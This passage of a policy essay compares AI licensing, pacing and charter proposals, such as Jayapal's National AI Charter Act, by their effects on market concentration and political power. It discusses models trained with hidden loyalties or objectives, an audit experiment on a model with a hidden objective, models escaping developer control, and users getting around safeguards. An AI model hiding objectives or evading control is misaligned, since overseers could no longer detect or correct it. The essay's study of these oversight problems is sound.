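| Who slows down | Leaders' progress | Followers' progress | Gap at the end, in months of normal progress | Time to close the gap at the followers' speed |
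|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 months | 12 months | 6 | 6 months |
| Only the leaders | 6 months | 12 months | 0 | None |
| Everyone | 6 months | 6 months | 6 | 12 months |

If only the leaders slow down, customers end the year with models six months behind where they would have been, and they may pay more because the leaders have stopped trying to outdo one another, but the leaders also lose their advantage. If everyone slows down, customers are just as badly off, and a follower needs twice as long to reach the leaders' current level.

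In his exchange with Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of the law would limit the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up". Such a law would not ordinarily protect incumbents, but it might if followers make progress mainly by learning from the leaders' latest models, because slowing the leaders would then slow them too.

Like a licence, pacing would do little to restrain the leaders unless it also covered the models they use internally.

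Other critics are more concerned about who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and argues that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence, saying that METR, an evaluator Amodei names, gets part of its funding from a philanthropy whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

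These objections concern political power and would apply even if every AI model were cheap. They are strongest against a private agreement that the companies run themselves. A law with independent inspectors and penalties would address much of Karpf's case, but it would also give officials more power.

The cartel charge is therefore strong against a private agreement to slow down, and weaker against a law that binds only the leaders. Neither version of the charge shows that protecting incumbents concentrates political power. The research on lobbying supports only the narrower conclusion that protected companies will probably have more influence over the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei himself has named AI companies as a source of risk because of their data centres, their models and their influence over users. If he is right, a rule that raised those companies'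 profits but let outsiders stop their most dangerous work could still be worth having.

### "The market is competitive, so no one can gain dangerous power"

This argument wrongly assumes that the only way to gain dangerous power through AI is to become the only seller of it. Chinese police gained more control over protesters while buying from an industry with many firms. An executive could also misuse an unreleased model, which doesn't count toward any company's market share.

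Competition protects customers from a supplier who threatens to cut them off, as long as they can switch in time. The US military could replace Anthropic, but needed months to do it. Zingales's work suggests that competition also makes it harder for any one company to dominate politics. Both are good reasons to want a competitive market, but competition doesn't protect people from a government that buys AI to use against them.

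Strong competition can even weaken the checks inside a company. Amodei and Karpf disagree about who should set the pace, but both think commercial pressure encourages a race to the bottom on safety. A developer afraid of losing its lead might require fewer people to approve an unusual use of a model, because each approval takes time.

A competitive market is evidence against one route to political power, through market dominance. Anyone arguing that no one can gain dangerous power also has to explain who would stop a government, or a developer's own executives, from misusing the technology.

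### "More developers would protect democracy"

This argument omits the premise that the additional developers would be able and willing to stop an abuse. Their ability to stop it depends partly on how many developers the abuser needs.

Suppose an official asks developers for help with something illegal, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. With n developers, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5<sup>n</sup>, and the chance that all agree is 0.5<sup>n</sup>.

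| Number of developers | Chance that at least one agrees | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 1.6% |

An official who wants to use AI to watch dissidents needs only one willing developer, so having more developers makes his task easier. Keeping the best AI from the opposition party before an election becomes much harder with more developers, because every one with a comparable model has to cooperate. The 50% figure is only for illustration, and the developers' decisions wouldn't be independent, because a government that threatened all of them at once could make them all more likely to agree.

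The developers must also have comparable capabilities. If one company is far ahead, six others with weaker models may be unable to detect or resist what it does. Openly published models may not solve this. Amodei argues that they shift power towards whoever has the most computing power, mostly the same leading companies. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Narechania and Sitaraman, who want stronger action against AI monopolies, also doubt that open models would be enough. Developers of open models still depend on a few suppliers of chips and cloud computing.

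With more developers, more organisations could also lose control of a dangerous model or let someone steal it. That added risk is easier to justify when the alternative is a single developer that nobody can expose or compete with. Forethought considered having one developer significantly riskier than having several. Going from one capable, independent developer to three could make a real difference to democracy. A tenth developer whose models were a year behind would do little to restrain the leader, though it could still supply people whom the others had refused.

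## Choosing licence terms with both concerns in view

Anyone drafting a licence has to settle who needs one, how officials decide on applications, and what developers must do in return. Each choice can affect market concentration and political power differently. The table compares eight possible terms with an otherwise similar licence that lacks them.

| Term | Market concentration | Concentration of political power |
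|---|---|---|
| Size threshold that exempts small developers | Lower (reasoning) | Little change, unless a small developer has a dangerous model (reasoning) |
| Cap on the number of licences | Higher (evidence) | Higher (reasoning) |
| Published criteria, deadlines and appeal | Lower (reasoning) | Lower (some evidence) |
| Cover for internal use as well as release | Little change (reasoning) | Lower (reasoning) |
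| Outside auditors | Slightly higher if auditors are scarce (reasoning) | Lower if they can see enough (some evidence) |
| Access for several independent bodies | Little change (reasoning) | Lower (reasoning) |
| Separation of infrastructure from models | Unclear (reasoning) | Probably lower (reasoning) |
| Limits on what the licensor may demand | Slightly lower (reasoning) | Lower (some evidence) |

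Ratings marked "evidence" are based on past events in AI or another industry. The others are untested inferences from how the licence term should work. The evidence is indirect because the United States has never had a statutory licence for frontier AI.

### Who needs a licence

A size threshold spares small developers, but it can exempt a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Using two tests would help. Spending or revenue could determine who pays for expensive duties such as audits, and a model's measured capabilities could determine whether officials can stop it in an emergency.

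A cap on the number of licences is the only term in the table that makes both problems worse. It limits entry, as taxi medallions and the old restrictions on new banks did. It should also increase officials' leverage, because a scarce licence is worth more and its holder has more to lose by refusing an official's request. The best argument for a cap is security, since fewer developers means fewer places from which someone could steal a dangerous model.

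A government can limit dangerous training without limiting the number of sellers as much. Forethought suggests that if a country put all its frontier development into one project, it could license several companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Those companies would still depend on the project, so they would be a weaker check than independent developers.

### Limits on officials

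Published criteria, deadlines and appeals help newcomers and make it harder for officials to refuse a licence for political reasons. Anthropic won one of its two cases against the government but has so far lost the other, which suggests that a right of appeal restrains officials much less when the law lets them act on broad grounds.

Anthropic has proposed much narrower grounds in a draft bill, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which summarises a Politico report. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and federal judges would decide it.

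Under those rules, an official couldn't credibly threaten to block a model over its answers about the president. But the rules might not cover a chief executive who used a model to plan an illegal seizure of power, unless the plan involved hacking. Congress could add attempts to overthrow constitutional government as a ground for blocking a model, but vague wording would give officials a new excuse to block models they disliked. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making models hard to stop.

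### Seeing inside the developer

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a rule can miss internal use. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the largest AI systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

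A licence can cover a developer's internal use of its models without hurting competition if it only requires the developer to keep records and have several people approve unusual uses. Requiring official approval for each experiment would be much more expensive and would give officials leverage over the developer's daily research.

Outside auditors can check those records if they have enough access. The House discussion draft of June 2026 would have given them unredacted materials and access to staff and systems, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The auditors would have judged whether a developer's safety plan was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the law.

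Some evidence suggests that the depth of access matters. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who asked teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. A team that could only question the model didn't find the objective, but the teams that could study its training data did. The experiment was small, and a developer trying to deceive its auditors might hide an objective better.

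There is less evidence about audits required by law. Of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's requires them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and those audits haven't started.

Auditors also need someone to report problems to. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could have chosen to receive all the non-public information from audits and would have shared enforcement with the federal government. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said this meant the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". A state attorney general might have been willing to act when federal officials weren't.

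### Which of Forethought's measures could a licence require?

Davidson and his co-authors propose several measures against AI-enabled coups. A licence could require some of them, but others would have to bind the government itself.

| Measure | Could a licence require it? |
|---|---|
| Models follow the law and refuse to help insert hidden loyalties | Yes, as a condition on how developers train them |
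| Auditors check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | Yes |
| Several independent bodies get access to powerful models | Yes, with security rules for those bodies |
| Government AI does not serve a party's interests | No, this needs a rule for officials |
| The military buys AI from several suppliers | No, this needs a rule on government purchasing |

Buying from several suppliers is one of the few measures that should help with both concerns. It gives a second or third developer a large customer, and it makes a hidden loyalty in one company's system less dangerous. But Forethought warns that several contractors may all build on one developer's AI. A hidden loyalty in that AI could then reach every system the military bought.

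A powerful leader could also remove many of these safeguards. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* makes the same point about people in positions of authority. Davidson and his co-authors still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many people would seize power only if it were easy. They also note that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms on its own. By the same reasoning, conditions that Congress writes into a licensing law should last longer than conditions the licensor can waive.

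### When wider access is dangerous

The aims conflict most directly over access. Letting more people use a powerful model should lower prices and make exclusive access less likely, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse or steal a dangerous capability.

Suppose each outside body with a copy of a model has a 2% chance each year of losing it to a thief. Suppose also that if the developer's executives abuse the model, each body has a 30% chance of missing the abuse or keeping quiet about it. If the bodies act independently, the risks are:

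| Bodies with a copy | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance that no body reports the abuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 18.3% | Less than 0.001% |

The first few bodies provide most of the protection against abuse, while the risk of theft keeps growing with each one added. These figures are illustrative and depend heavily on the bodies being independent of each other. If one president could dismiss the heads of all three, they might all keep quiet, and having three would be little better than having one. The theft risk could be much lower if the bodies used the model on the developer's computers instead of holding copies.

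Forethought proposes varying access by capability. It would widely share AI that is good at strategy, because many people could benefit from it and one group could gain a large advantage by keeping it to itself. Tools for finding software flaws would go first to people who defend critical systems, under supervision, and then to more people once those defenders had fixed the worst flaws. Few people could use military capabilities, which several government bodies would oversee.

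This is a sensible compromise, but it is harder to apply to a model that is good at both strategy and hacking. A developer could offer versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, though a user who gets around the safeguards may recover the dangerous capability. Whoever chooses the first defenders also gains power, so a licence should include published criteria for joining that group.

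### The National AI Charter Act

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework combines many of these terms with a major restructuring of the industry. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, according to her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). In the Capitol Forum opinion article *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal argues that allowing only companies that comply to operate would "break Big Tech's grip on AI" and let responsible alternatives emerge.

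That could happen if the terms mainly restricted the largest companies. But small companies would also need a charter, and a company's value would determine only who granted it.

#### Approval by Congress

Under a proposal reported by Broadband Breakfast, Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Companies would need new approval every ten years.

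A company's value is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and investors can value a start-up at $1 billion before it has sold anything. Such a start-up might run out of money while waiting for Congress to decide on its application. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but Saxena reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. If 200 AI companies were worth more than $1 billion (an illustrative number), Congress would have to decide an average of 20 renewals a year as well as new applications. Unless a deadline or temporary charter protected newcomers, this licence term would probably raise market concentration.

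The effect on political power is more mixed. Legislators answer to voters, and requiring Congress's approval would make it harder for a president to give charters to friendly companies. The ten-year limit would also give the public a regular chance to reconsider a company's position, although AI can change a great deal in that time.

But legislators could demand favours in return for their votes, such as a data centre in their district, campaign donations or changes to a chatbot's answers. Committee chairs might gain the most, because they could delay a charter without a public vote. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs have already lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their authority over it.

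The United States tried something similar in 1816, when Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a twenty-year charter. The bank sought an early renewal in 1832, but the renewal became an issue in that year's presidential election, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill. The bank had influence too. Senator Daniel Webster, one of its leading defenders, was also on its payroll as a lawyer, and in 1833 he wrote to remind its president that his usual payment was late. The case shows that renewals can give politicians and companies leverage over each other, though we can't infer from one bank two centuries ago how Congress would treat AI companies.

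It would be safer for Congress to write the criteria and leave individual licensing decisions to an agency, with appeals to a court. Voters could still hold legislators responsible for the rules, but a company would have less reason to buy legislators' votes.

#### Separation of infrastructure from AI systems

Jayapal's framework would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. It would also bar AI companies from search and social media and ban cross-ownership stakes.

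Google is the clearest test of separation, because it designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and a search engine, trains Gemini, and has invested in Anthropic. If it sold Gemini to an independent owner, the concentration index based on Menlo Ventures' late-2025 market-share figures would stay at 2,770. If it closed Gemini and its business customers moved to the remaining developers in proportion to their shares, the index would be at least 3,732. Separation could therefore preserve a competitor or remove one, depending on whether Google found a buyer who could afford to keep training models.

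The ban on cross-ownership could also take away one of the main sources of funding for new developers. Anthropic might have struggled to reach the frontier without investors as large as Amazon and Google, even if those investors gained influence in return.

Separation should make it harder for one group of executives to control everything needed to build and use a powerful model. Forethought recommends something similar, including discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. A separate cloud company might notice a suspicious training run and refuse to continue it. But separation alone wouldn't create more chip makers, so Nvidia could remain just as dominant.

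#### Board seats for workers and the public

Company boards would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. These terms should have little direct effect on competition, though finding suitable people would cost a small company proportionally more.

These directors could make it harder for a chief executive to keep a dangerous project secret, but other directors could outvote them. To restrain anyone, these directors would need information about unreleased models and the freedom to report abuses to someone outside the company. If politicians choose the public's representative, the seat could give them another way to influence the company.

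Labour representation could also prevent AI companies from forcing employees to train systems designed to replace them. If this kept more people involved in AI research, more employees could notice an abuse.

#### Government testing and shutdown

High-risk systems would need to pass tests in isolated government facilities to get federal approval. Like other pre-release reviews, this could favour incumbents and would not cover internal use. The framework would at least let certified non-profit organisations test systems already in use, so officials wouldn't be the only outsiders looking for problems.

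Federal inspectors could also order a company to trigger an emergency shutdown. Senator John Kennedy wants companies, not the government, to control any shutdown switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*. His approach would protect companies from political pressure, but it would rely on executives to stop their own models. A better rule might let inspectors order a shutdown for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

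The government could withdraw a company's charter for serious violations, a step that Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares to a "corporate death penalty". This threat may deter small companies more than large ones, because officials would hesitate to close a company whose models ran hospitals and banks. Smaller penalties and a plan for moving customers to other suppliers would make enforcement more credible.

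#### Gaps in the definitions

Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Under a broad definition, a hospital that adapts an openly published model might need a charter, while under a narrow one, a large developer might move its most important work into a subsidiary that the definition didn't cover.

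"Infrastructure" needs a clear definition too. If it includes any data centre that a developer owns, the rule could make developers more dependent on the large cloud companies. If it covers only the sale of computing power to others, a developer could own enormous data centres and keep full control of them.

These gaps affect both concerns. Uncertainty discourages investors in new companies and gives a lot of discretion to whoever interprets the definitions later. An official could apply a broad definition to a critic and a narrow one to a friend.

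### Signs that a licence is failing

A badly designed licence may look fine at first. Each warning sign in this table can also have an innocent explanation, which someone should check before blaming the licence.

| Concern | Warning sign | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration | Fewer new developers apply, or more give up while waiting | Computing became more expensive |
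| Market concentration | Newcomers wait longer than incumbents for similar models | Their applications were incomplete |
| Market concentration | Prices for the same quality of work stop falling | Chips or electricity are in short supply |
| Political power | Developers that criticise the government wait longer or face more conditions | Their models are more dangerous |
| Political power | Officials demand changes unrelated to the law's stated aims | A court or another law required the change |
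| Political power | Unreleased models get further ahead of released ones, and fewer insiders can use them | Developers are containing a real danger |
| Political power | Auditors report abuses and nothing happens | The developer fixed them privately |

Many of these comparisons need records from before the licence began, such as prices, the number of developers training frontier models, and the gap between internal and released models. Without them, a rise in concentration caused by expensive chips could be mistaken for an effect of the licence, or the reverse.

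The licensor shouldn't be the only body collecting this information, because it has an interest in the licence appearing to work. An independent auditor could compare waiting times and conditions across similar applications, publish the results, and give legislators from every major party any details that had to stay secret. The auditor would also need to see cases where a developer changed its plans after an informal call from an official, since those wouldn't appear in the figures for refused licences.
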